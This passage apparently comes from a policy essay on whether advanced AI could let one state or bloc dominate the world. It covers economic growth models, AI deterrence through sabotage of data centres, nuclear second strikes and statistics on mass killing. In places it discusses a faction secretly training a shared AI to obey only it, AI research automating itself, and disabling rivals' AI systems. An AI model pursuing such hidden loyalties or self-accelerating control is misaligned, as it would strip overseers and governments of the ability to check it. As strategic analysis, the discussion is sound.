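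The lag between the best closed AI models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives some evidence of how long a lead in AI models lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. It also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

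How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast the economy is growing. Davidson expects robots and factories to double about once a year soon after AGI arrives. At that pace, a country four months ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have an economy about 26% larger. If robots and factories doubled every month, the leader would be four doublings ahead, so its economy would be 16 times as large and produce 94% of the two countries' combined output.

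Epoch AI's measurement is only a rough guide to leads between countries, because it compares open models with closed ones and measures test performance, not the supply of chips, electricity or robots. A country that can download a model still needs computers to run it. The strongest open models in Epoch AI's data, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their models.

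The US government restricts some chip sales, but in 2026 it wants American AI used around the world, so it does not seem to be trying to outgrow other countries by hoarding technology. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper on whether AI might split rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, describes a strategy of dominance "through technology exports". These exports could give Washington great influence over its customers, but they would also give those customers equipment and know-how.

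### Whether growth could accelerate that much

Everything above assumes that growth will reinforce itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers must be greater than 1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, which they put at about 1. The second is how much AI capabilities improve when algorithms do, which is about 6.5 on their scale. The third, which they know least about, is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. This third number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capability would have to make AI research at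 least 15% more productive.

The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% a point, which comes from spreading a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic had reported that its models made them four times as productive, and models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The paper considers the engineers' figure very likely too high. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same period.

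This is good evidence that the feedback was too weak over that period, but poor evidence about the next few years, because the 9% is an average and the latest points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. The paper predicts that the figure will keep rising. Two researchers who worked on the paper later wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, in a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

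The test also covers only AI research, whereas Davidson's argument depends on mines and factories speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. A country might then be years ahead in mathematics and dangerously strong in cyberwarfare, but still not be self-sufficient because it imports its electric motors.

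An economy could also accelerate through feedback loops that this test leaves out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how discoveries in one industry help research in others, and how higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of research elsewhere automated, growth became infinite within six years, as it does in the equation above. Modest automation outside software could therefore be enough in such a model, though the result doesn't show that anyone is about to automate software research completely.

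Most economists do not expect such fast growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. If that happened, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was still only 3.5%.

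At those rates no country would outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States grew at 3.5% and everyone else at 2.5%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 30% in 25 years. But the economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050. If the United States managed 7% for 25 years while the rest stayed at 2.5%, its share would reach about 49%, almost exactly Davidson's threshold.

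The economists' reasons deserve some weight, since power stations and factories take years to build, businesses adopt new tools slowly, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. But no economy has been able to manufacture its own workforce, so past growth can't establish what would happen if one could. A forecast of 3.5% seems low for a world in which robots do almost all industrial work better than people. It may mostly reflect the economists' doubt that such robots would spread quickly.

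Davidson himself found that the need to build factories and equipment could stop even a very fast leader from outgrowing the rest of the world. He imagined a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it had nine months before others caught up in AI, its factories would have to double every month to overtake the rest. He initially thought this unlikely, but later found it more plausible because the company's AI might improve a great deal before the nine months began.

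### Making the lead permanent

Even if a leader reached 90% of world output, its rivals could eventually catch up once it ran out of new technology to discover. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet controls, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would keep an overwhelming advantage even if everyone had the same technology.

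It is unclear whether competition for resources in space would extend the leader's advantage. If each country took resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of them, and its rivals would still be able to compete. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with a modest lead might become totally dominant. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it would restrain a dominant state only if others could enforce it.

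Other countries might act before any of this happened. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on whether one company or government could come to dominate through AI, argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if its power passes a self-sustaining threshold before those it threatens can recognise the danger, unite and respond. The essay points out that Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all did well at first and then slowed down, which gave even countries that were bitter enemies of each other time to unite against them.

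Those three were conquerors, so it was obvious what they were doing. A country that was only growing its economy would be harder to rally against, especially if it sold cheap medicines to the countries that should be worried. Some of those countries might still attack its data centres to slow it down.

### Whether members of a bloc would check one another

If a bloc did outgrow the rest, no outsider could restrain it. Its members might still restrain one another, which is one of the main arguments for having several countries build AGI together.

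Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the first project to build AGI, whoever runs it. Someone must decide what the AI should obey, and the project's governing board will probably keep the final say. If AGI quickly leads to far more capable systems, the board will control those too. It might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board would then decide what happens to the world, including whether to give any power back.

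Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach that position, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A government project has no government above it, but foreign states might threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until they got a copy of the AI. A project run by several governments would be harder to threaten because it would have more military force and fewer potential enemies, and might include the entire chip supply chain.

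The same arrangement would add checks inside the bloc but remove those outside it. Forethought thinks this is worthwhile if a world government is coming anyway, because the other members can oppose one that turns authoritarian. It favours a coalition of democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to surrender so much power to a global vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

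Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a fair way to count how many moral views influence the future, but it is little comfort to people outside the coalition, who have no vote whether one foreigner rules or 100 million do.

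The details are meant to keep any member from taking over. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, as it was for the satellite organisation Intelsat, and members would renegotiate it after some years. Non-member countries would receive large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty. The renegotiation is a weak point, because a member that controlled the machines by then would have little reason to accept an equal bargain.

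Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more competitive coalition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted democracies to gain a clear lead in AI by moving fast, securing their supply chains and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use that lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported their strategy of promoting democracy. He hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually choose the same bargain.

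Such a coalition could do a great deal for people in other countries by offering their rulers new medicines and cheap energy on the condition that they close their prison camps. Rulers might value these more than anything foreigners can offer now. But the members might let a ruler keep the camps if he supported the coalition's foreign policy, as democracies have often done with useful allies. The bargain also gives outsiders no way to restrain the coalition itself.

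A coup could remove the checks among members too. Forethought's plan relies on votes, which matter only if the people and machines that carry out decisions obey the result. If a small group in the leading country secretly trained the shared AI to follow its orders, the other governments could outvote it to no effect. Letting each member run its own copy would make such a coup harder, because the others could respond with their own AI. But it would also give outsiders more places to steal the system from, so the bloc would have to weigh the risk of a coup against the risk of theft.

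A bloc could also split later, which Davidson treats as a fourth objection to his growth argument. He imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If each winning group kept splitting this way, only two people would be left after seven rounds. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

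Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them. Some groups might take the risk. Members might use AI to make binding promises never to split, or share an ideology that no smaller group would have. If the winner were a single country, its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government most convincing.

Neither is very reassuring about a bloc of separate states. A shared belief in democracy would hold the members together only while they all remained democratic, and they would need protection most when one of them stopped being democratic. A bloc also has no government above its members, unless they create one with enough force to coerce the strongest member. On Davidson's rough figures, the United States accounts for about 49.5% of the output of the bloc described above. A small gain from AI would give it more than half,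 and it could then outgrow its partners on its own. If it also ran most of the data centres, the others might lose their ability to constrain it well before a formal split became a concern.

Members' willingness to restrain another member would also depend on whom it was hurting. They would object quickly if one of them tried to seize the shared AI, because they would be the next victims. They might be much slower to defend a minority inside a country whose vote they needed. For several years Poland and Hungary could each count on the other to veto the European Union's strongest sanctions over the rule of law, which required all the other members to agree. The open internal borders that Somin mentioned might protect a persecuted minority better than votes on a governing board.

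## What deterrence between AI powers would protect

If no country or bloc outgrows the rest, several powers will coexist, and each will want to deter the others from attacking it. Nuclear-armed states already do this with a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. They usually have it because some of their missiles are on submarines or trucks that an enemy can't reliably find. An invader would therefore risk losing its own cities.

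Deterrence shields a government's conduct at home as well as its territory. A foreign army that is afraid to invade to seize a province will also be afraid to invade to free prisoners. The government doesn't have to threaten anyone over the prisoners, because foreign generals will rule out an invasion on their own.

No foreign power appears to have ever intervened militarily to stop a nuclear-armed state from abusing its own people, though several such states have given cause. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, its camps and labour colonies held more than two million people. China tested its first in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution began. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since at least 2006 and still runs political prison camps.

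Foreign forces have attacked nuclear-armed states for other reasons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024 while Russia was invading Ukraine. Pakistan's backing of insurgents in Indian-controlled Kashmir comes closest to an exception, since Pakistani leaders often point to Indian abuses there, but Pakistan also claims the territory.

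It's hard to say how much of this record nuclear weapons explain. Governments rarely send armies to stop abuses anywhere, and no foreign army had tried to close Stalin's camps before the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, but it did not bomb Russia when Russia began bombarding Grozny, the Chechen capital, later that year. Russia's nuclear weapons are an obvious reason for the difference, but Russia was also a far larger country than Yugoslavia, with a far larger army.

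Rulers seem to think nuclear weapons matter. NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, eight years after Muammar Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep theirs. Vietnam was able to overthrow Cambodia's Khmer Rouge in 1979 partly because the regime could not destroy Hanoi.

A nuclear arsenal doesn't block milder kinds of pressure. South Africa secretly built several bombs around the 1980s, and other countries still imposed sanctions on it over apartheid. If a state were both nuclear-armed and self-sufficient, outsiders would lose the option of sanctions too.

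### How MAIM would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* extends deterrence to the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would try to wreck a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into total superiority. When every power knows this, the result is a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

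A worried state would start by spying on the project and could then move on to covert sabotage. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists more severe measures, including cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres and even physical strikes on the computers and power supplies needed for training. The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, enforced by air strikes on data centres that violated it.

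The trigger is a bid for dominance, which in practice mostly means an "intelligence recursion", where AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They expect the first state to achieve it could pull far ahead of its rivals or lose control of what it had built. Either outcome gives other countries, including the state's allies, a reason to intervene.

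Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes the parallel that MAIM draws with mutual assured destruction. The two differ in that a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Wildeford and Delaney objected that AI sabotage lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage needs neither, since it ruins a training run no matter who carries it out.

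They expect the standoff to hold because AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and the best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A government could harden its project, but doing so would slow the project down and alert rivals.

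### Whether rivals could see it coming and stop it

Rivals can sabotage a project in time only if they know what it is doing. MIRI says one of MAIM's key assumptions is that there is some stage of AI progress that outsiders can watch for and interrupt. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that if it turned out to be faster, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

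Inspections would get harder over time. A government can spot a training run that needs a huge data centre, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 400 in five years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the faster rate, few enough to fit in a small room. Barnett also warns that states may refuse to let foreigners inspect military data centres, and that new methods may let developers spread one training run over many small sites.

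Another complaint is that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the recursion is one, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have held back for other reasons. The recursion is also a blurry line, because the share of AI research that machines do could rise gradually for years, and there might be no clear point at which a lab went from assisted to automated.

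Ambiguity may also lead a government to put its effort into hiding its data centres. If it doesn't know how much automation its rivals will tolerate, it can't be sure that stopping at any given point will spare the data centres.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues questioned whether MAIM would deter anyone at all. Their point, as Hendrycks and Khoja report it, is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project gets sabotaged. A simple calculation with invented numbers helps. Suppose that a government values winning at 100 and would waste 10 if its rivals wrecked the project, and let q be the chance that they succeed. It gains by carrying on whenever

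(1 − q) × 100 > q × 10

so its rivals need about a 91% chance of success before the threat alone stops it. Their chances may be good at first, while data centres are exposed, but probably won't stay that high.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't give up. Repeated sabotage slows the project, and the state can't spend the same money on both defence and research. A state that ignores every warning also reveals its intentions. That is reasonable, but it describes a long campaign of sabotage between nuclear powers, which is more dangerous than a threat that nobody has to carry out.

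The critics worry that this campaign could lead to war. A government with poor intelligence might strike a harmless project, or strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but blame them on the race to superintelligence. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They think MAIM would reduce the danger by giving states steps short of war to try first and a reason to talk.

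MAIM's defenders are right that the danger exists with or without it, but that doesn't show that MAIM reduces the danger. A doctrine that treats bombing data centres as self-defence might make governments readier to bomb them. The defenders' comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme is also less encouraging than it looks, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the countries most likely to seek dominance in AI have them.

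Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on inspections and limits that they trust more. They do not claim that MAIM would last. They argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some way to catch and stop cheats, and that the threat of sabotage could provide one.

### What MAIM would leave alone

If MAIM worked perfectly, two powers might inspect each other's data centres, never attempt a recursion, and stay roughly level for thirty years. One of them could also keep a tenth of its population in camps guarded by machines without breaking any rule. Its rival would have no reason under MAIM to intervene, and would be foolish to risk the arrangement by trying.

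By stopping any one state from monopolizing superintelligence, MAIM would still protect people from a worse outcome, a totalitarian regime that rules everyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with such a monopoly might use AI surveillance to build "an unshakable totalitarian regime". MAIM would not stop several powers from each building a smaller regime of this kind at home, because ordinary surveillance and robot police don't require superintelligence.

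MAIM might also unintentionally help people living under the AI powers. If it slowed AI progress, rulers would need human soldiers and officials for longer. Regular inspections would also bring in foreigners, some of whom might notice things beyond what they came to inspect. But a state that can't race ahead in AI research could try to get ahead by automating its factories, ministries and army faster than its rivals. Parity in AI models doesn't stop this race to automate, which is the race that makes people unnecessary.

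Outsiders might be able to use the same methods against repression itself, because an automated police force runs on computers, which can fail. A ruler who replaced a million policemen with machines would have removed the danger of mutiny, but might have given foreign hackers a way to switch off the police. This would be a new external check, and in principle a strong one, since it would disable the police without starving or bombing the people they repress.

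Outsiders would find it hard to disable a government's AI police systems. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a government could spread these systems over thousands of small sites. Outsiders would have to disable many of them at once and keep them disabled. The ruler would also regard the attack as an attempt at overthrow, and that is when a nuclear power is most likely to consider using its nuclear weapons. A rival might still attack during a war for its own purposes, but it seems unlikely to do so in peacetime for the sake of the prisoners.

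Deterrence could even make foreign governments quieter about abuses. Officials who have spent years negotiating inspections of data centres will not want a colleague to upset the talks by raising the subject of prison camps. Rivals can sometimes put both subjects into one deal, as they did in the Helsinki accords of 1975, when the Soviet bloc won recognition of Europe's borders and signed up to human rights commitments. But the Soviet leaders signed because they badly wanted that recognition, and they treated the human rights commitments as mere words. In Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four, the superstates are locked in a stalemate and nobody outside speaks for their subjects.

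### Whether a second strike would survive AI

The argument so far assumes that the powers can still destroy one another. If AI let one of them disarm the rest, the balance between them would end and that power would dominate the world, possibly within a few years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) had some influence in Washington, thinks the military advantage of superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He imagines better sensors to find missiles, and robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who hold this view also expect cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

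In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are more doubtful. They point out that the attacker must reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it can accept, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. They cite other researchers in support, including one who concludes that a state would probably not gain a decisive strategic advantage by being the only one with powerful AI.

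An attacker would need near-perfect success to prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, and an attacker destroys 95% of them in a surprise strike and shoots down 95% of the rest. Fifty warheads would survive the strike and two or three would get through, which could still kill millions of people. If the attacker managed 99% at both stages, ten warheads would survive the strike, and there would still be roughly a 10% chance that at least one got through.

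That calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, but real failures would probably be linked. A hidden flaw in the victim's command network might disable all of its missiles at once, while a decoy the attacker hadn't foreseen might let most of them through. The attacker couldn't test the whole system beforehand, and a mistake would mean losing some of its own cities. A cautious government would probably wait for much better odds than its engineers could honestly promise.

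A state threatened with a disarming strike would also respond. It could build more missiles, hide them better, or use its own AI to look for weaknesses in its command network. It might also adopt more dangerous policies, such as launching as soon as its sensors reported an attack or letting junior officers fire without orders. These policies would make a disarming strike less attractive but increase the risk of accidental war.

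Patell and Guest explain that foreign governments might start a preventive war if they believed, even wrongly, that the United States would soon be able to destroy them. A government that expected to lose its deterrent next year would have a strong reason to use its remaining leverage before then.

If a cruel government lost its deterrent, the people living under it could end up better or worse off, just as they could if it were conquered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing an AI race is much less frightening if the winner gets no decisive advantage, because the other nations together could still resist it. This is reassuring for the losing governments, but for their subjects only if those subjects would be worse off under the winner.

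Even a well-meaning winner might not use its power on behalf of those subjects. Aschenbrenner wants the United States, once it is clearly winning, to offer China and other rivals a deal. They would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and guarantee "noninterference in their affairs". The deal could avert a desperate last attack, but the one state able to stop other governments' cruelty would have promised not to interfere.

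### Designs that try to do more

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states. They see two obstacles. Incentives that bind a government today may matter little to it once it is vastly more powerful, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Relying on voters to punish a president who breaks the promise gives rivals little protection if voters like the results.

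Complete reassurance may be unnecessary. Suppose that a rival sees a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States is on course to get it, and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk. If American promises halve the last figure, the risk falls to 5%, which might be enough to prevent a war. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Patell and Guest.)

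Under this strategy the United States would mostly restrain itself, with help from public opinion, its institutions and perhaps its AI systems. This would benefit foreign governments, but the plan does not cover how they treat their people, and extending it to do so would be difficult. One measure on Patell and Guest's list is to write respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour. A model that followed such a specification might refuse to help free another country's prisoners. An exception for atrocities would solve that problem, but it would make the strategy less reassuring, especially to the governments with the most to hide.

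Hardware could make states' promises harder to break. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove to foreigners what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden computations. In the stricter version, the chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had cryptographically signed them, so no government could change them alone.

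Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee. One would preserve the balance of power, for example by capping the computing power used in training or by letting each bloc disable much of the others' AI hardware. The other would let a leader pull ahead as long as it didn't threaten other states' sovereignty, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They expect leaders to prefer the second kind. But a state that accepted it might be too far behind to catch up by the time someone invented an unforeseen way to disarm it.

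They also ask whether governments would keep such an agreement. In a simplified version of their calculation, the present balance is worth 1 to each side, victory 1.5, and defeat 0. A state that cheats first and has a 75% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 1.125. If the renewed race brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, and catastrophe is no worse than defeat, the payoff falls to about 1.01. If catastrophe is somewhat worse than defeat, the payoff falls below 1, and the state does better by keeping the agreement. These are the values governments assign, and a dictator's prisoners may value the present balance very differently than he does.

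The chips would enforce the rules against every participating state, on the authority of the states that signed them. Aarne and Petrie want the system confined to genuine threats to international security, to prevent abuse. That limit is sensible, but it excludes a government's cruelty to its own people. If changes to the rules needed unanimous consent, a repressive government could veto its inclusion. The chips might not detect repression anyway, since Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could distinguish a drone dropping packages from one dropping bombs.

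A footnote in their report comes closer to addressing the problem. If a country's army consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems controls the country, so hardware that enforces a proper chain of command could help keep the army under democratic control. The hardware could be strengthened by also requiring foreign signatures, so that a president who wanted to turn the army on the public would need other governments' consent to change its instructions. States are unlikely to give foreigners a say over their armies in wartime, but they might accept a narrower rule that only stopped one person from taking sole control. The hardware would have to be installed while the country still had a government worth protecting.

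Multi-sovereign deterrence, proposed in 2026, directly addresses the concentration of power within states by trying to end the race to automate, which would continue even if states had equal AI capabilities. An international organisation would gather most advanced computing power into a few monitored sites, supervise its use, and share the resulting technology among members. Governments would then have less to gain from racing and would be freer to keep people in charge.

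To enforce the rules, the organisation could cut off a member that misused AI or refused inspections. A large minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off a dangerous project even if the organisation objected. As a last resort, a state could bomb the computing sites, which would be far from cities. The last two powers are also meant to work against the organisation itself, in case somebody captures it.

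The system would still protect people from their own governments only indirectly. It would monitor how governments used AI, and members could decide that automated persecution counted as misuse. With ten equal members and a 30% threshold, three could shut down a persecuting government's AI systems, and that coalition would be much easier to assemble than one willing to invade. But any other three could do the same to a democracy that sheltered their dissidents. The design also requires the strongest powers to hand over the machines that make them strong before anyone knows whether they would have won the race. A government that had already built robot police could keep running them on older chips at home.

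### Threats against whole populations

Researchers who study suffering risks, meaning the danger of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history, also object to a world of several hostile powers because such powers might threaten to harm one another's populations to get their way, and sometimes carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence already works partly this way, by threatening cities. Advanced AI could allow worse threats, because a power that could capture people and keep them alive could threaten to make them suffer as well as to kill them.

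A threat that succeeds hurts nobody directly, but one that fails may be carried out. Each side may misjudge how much the other will endure, or a government may carry out a threat so that people believe its next one. A government might also hand the decision to a machine that can't back down, hoping to make the other side give way. If both sides do this, neither can back down. If the powers exchange one such threat every ten years, and each has a 2% chance of being carried out, the chance that at least one is carried out over a century is about 18%.

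AI could also make such disasters rarer, for instance by helping governments judge one another's intentions or make binding agreements. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. A hegemon would have no equals to exchange these threats with, so a single power looks safer on this count alone. But it would also be free to commit the same acts against its own subjects without threatening anyone first.

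These threats work best against governments that care about people. A ruler who is indifferent to his subjects has little reason to give in when a rival threatens them, while a democracy might concede a great deal. Concern for foreigners can be exploited in the same way. If a democracy shows that it would pay to protect another state's prisoners, that state's ruler can threaten to hurt them unless it pays, and has a reason to take more prisoners.

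## Statistical studies of foreign rivalry, trade and mass killing

Political scientists have tested whether governments with foreign enemies, or with many trading partners, are more or less likely to kill large numbers of their own people. Most of this work covers genocide and politicide since the Second World War. Killers choose the victims of a genocide for their communal identity, such as ethnicity or religion, and the victims of a politicide for their political opposition.

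Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, lists 37 episodes of mass killing that began between 1955 and 1998, and several other researchers have used her list. An episode qualifies if a government or one side in a civil war pursued a sustained policy of destroying a group in whole or in part, with no minimum number of deaths. Harff estimates that nearly 50 such episodes since 1945 killed 12 to 22 million people, more than all the wars of the period. Her list leaves out torture, slavery and prison camps unless they were part of an attempt to destroy a group, so it covers only the worst kinds of internal cruelty.

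### Foreign enemies and suspected allies at home

An interstate rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states treat each other as military threats. Uzonyi (2018), in *Interstate rivalry, genocide, and politicide*, compared every country in every year from 1955 to 2011 and found that states with such a rival were more likely to commit genocide or politicide. In his account, military tension directly raises the risk by making a government readier to answer dissent with mass killing. Rivalry also raises it indirectly by making foreign and civil wars more likely. According to Hoeffler's (2016) survey of the statistical literature, *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 happened during civil wars.

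Gibbon expected a tyrant's fear of his enemies to restrain him. In these data, governments with enemies to fear killed more.

One reason is that a foreign threat can make rulers see a group at home as the enemy's ally. The Ottoman government accused its Armenian subjects of siding with Russia in 1915 and used the charge to justify destroying them. In 1937 Stalin's government deported about 170,000 Soviet Koreans to Central Asia, supposedly to stop Japanese espionage, though many of them had left Korea to escape Japanese rule. Such a ruler may see the group as more dangerous as the foreign enemy grows stronger.

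Hong and Kim (2019), in *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?*, tested a narrower version of this idea on data from 1955 to 2010. They looked at countries with a territorial rivalry or an open territorial claim, because disputes over land arouse people more than disputes over policy. These countries were more likely to begin a mass killing only if their leaders held an exclusionary ideology, a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. The result held when Hong and Kim controlled for wars and when they included only years of acute upheaval. Non-territorial threats showed little sign of the same effect.

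India and Pakistan illustrate why rivalry alone explains so little. They have been rivals over Kashmir since 1947, so each has faced much the same threat, but Harff's list contains two episodes in Pakistan and none in India.

A contest for AI dominance is not in itself a dispute over land, which is mildly reassuring. But China claims Taiwan and disputes its border with India, and Harff coded its government as holding an exclusionary ideology throughout the years she studied. Automation would not obviously make such a government less suspicious. Better surveillance could help it find spies and leave the rest of a group alone, but only if it wanted to know who was innocent. Stalin's government had no evidence against most of the Koreans it deported and does not seem to have looked for any.

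Hong and Kim also criticise Uzonyi's method. He counted every year in which killing was going on, whereas they counted only the year in which it began, so a ten-year killing counts ten times by his method and once by theirs. His result could therefore partly mean that killings last longer in states with rivals, and what prolongs a killing may differ from what starts it.

Rivals can also cut a killing short, which a study of when killings begin can't detect. Three episodes on Harff's list ended when a neighbouring army invaded: Pakistan's in what is now Bangladesh in December 1971, Cambodia's in January 1979 and Idi Amin's in Uganda in April 1979. Cambodia's rivalry with Vietnam contributed to both the killing and its end. In 1978 the Khmer Rouge massacred people in the east of the country as supposed Vietnamese sympathisers, and within a year the Vietnamese army had overthrown the regime.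 (In Uganda the relief was short, because the government that took power in late 1980 began a new round of killing.)

None of the three invasions was mainly a rescue, and none of the three regimes had nuclear weapons. The same rivalry between nuclear powers might have increased the danger to suspect groups without offering them any prospect of liberation, and hostility between two AI powers could do the same.

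Uzonyi's result doesn't show that people would be safer under a hegemon. The states without rivals in his data were mostly ordinary countries that got on with their neighbours. They still lived among stronger states, bought goods abroad and could lose a war. There has been no hegemon since 1955, so the data can't show how one behaves.

A count of genocides would also miss any reduction that rivalry brought about in abuses short of genocide. Cold War competition, for example, put pressure on American presidents to support civil rights. Governments facing a rival may court one group and persecute another, depending on which side they expect each group to take.

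### Trade openness as a warning sign

Harff's 2003 paper contains the main statistical evidence that trade might protect people. The CIA had commissioned the work in 1998, after President Clinton asked for better early warning of genocide. Harff examined 126 episodes of internal war or regime collapse that began between 1955 and 1997, looking for what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or politicide from the 91 that did not. Comparing only countries in crisis avoids the trivial finding that Rwanda was at greater risk than Canada.

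Harff found six risk factors: a history of political upheaval, an earlier genocide, an exclusionary ideology, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and low trade openness (exports plus imports as a percentage of a country's output). She compared a country a quarter of the way up the range of openness with one three quarters of the way up, which traded roughly twice as much relative to its output. The less open country had 2.58 times the odds of genocide or politicide, a result statistically significant at the 1% level.

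The difference in probability depends on how dangerous the country already is:

| Other risk factors | High trade openness | Low trade openness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 7% |
| Much past upheaval | 4.7% | 11% |
| Much past upheaval and an autocratic government | about 14% | 30% |

These are Harff's figures except for the 14%, which follows from her odds ratio. Harff describes the 7% as an addition to the 2.8%, but the odds ratio fits only if 7% is the total. The estimates are imprecise; for example, her 95% interval for the 30% runs from 16% to 50%.

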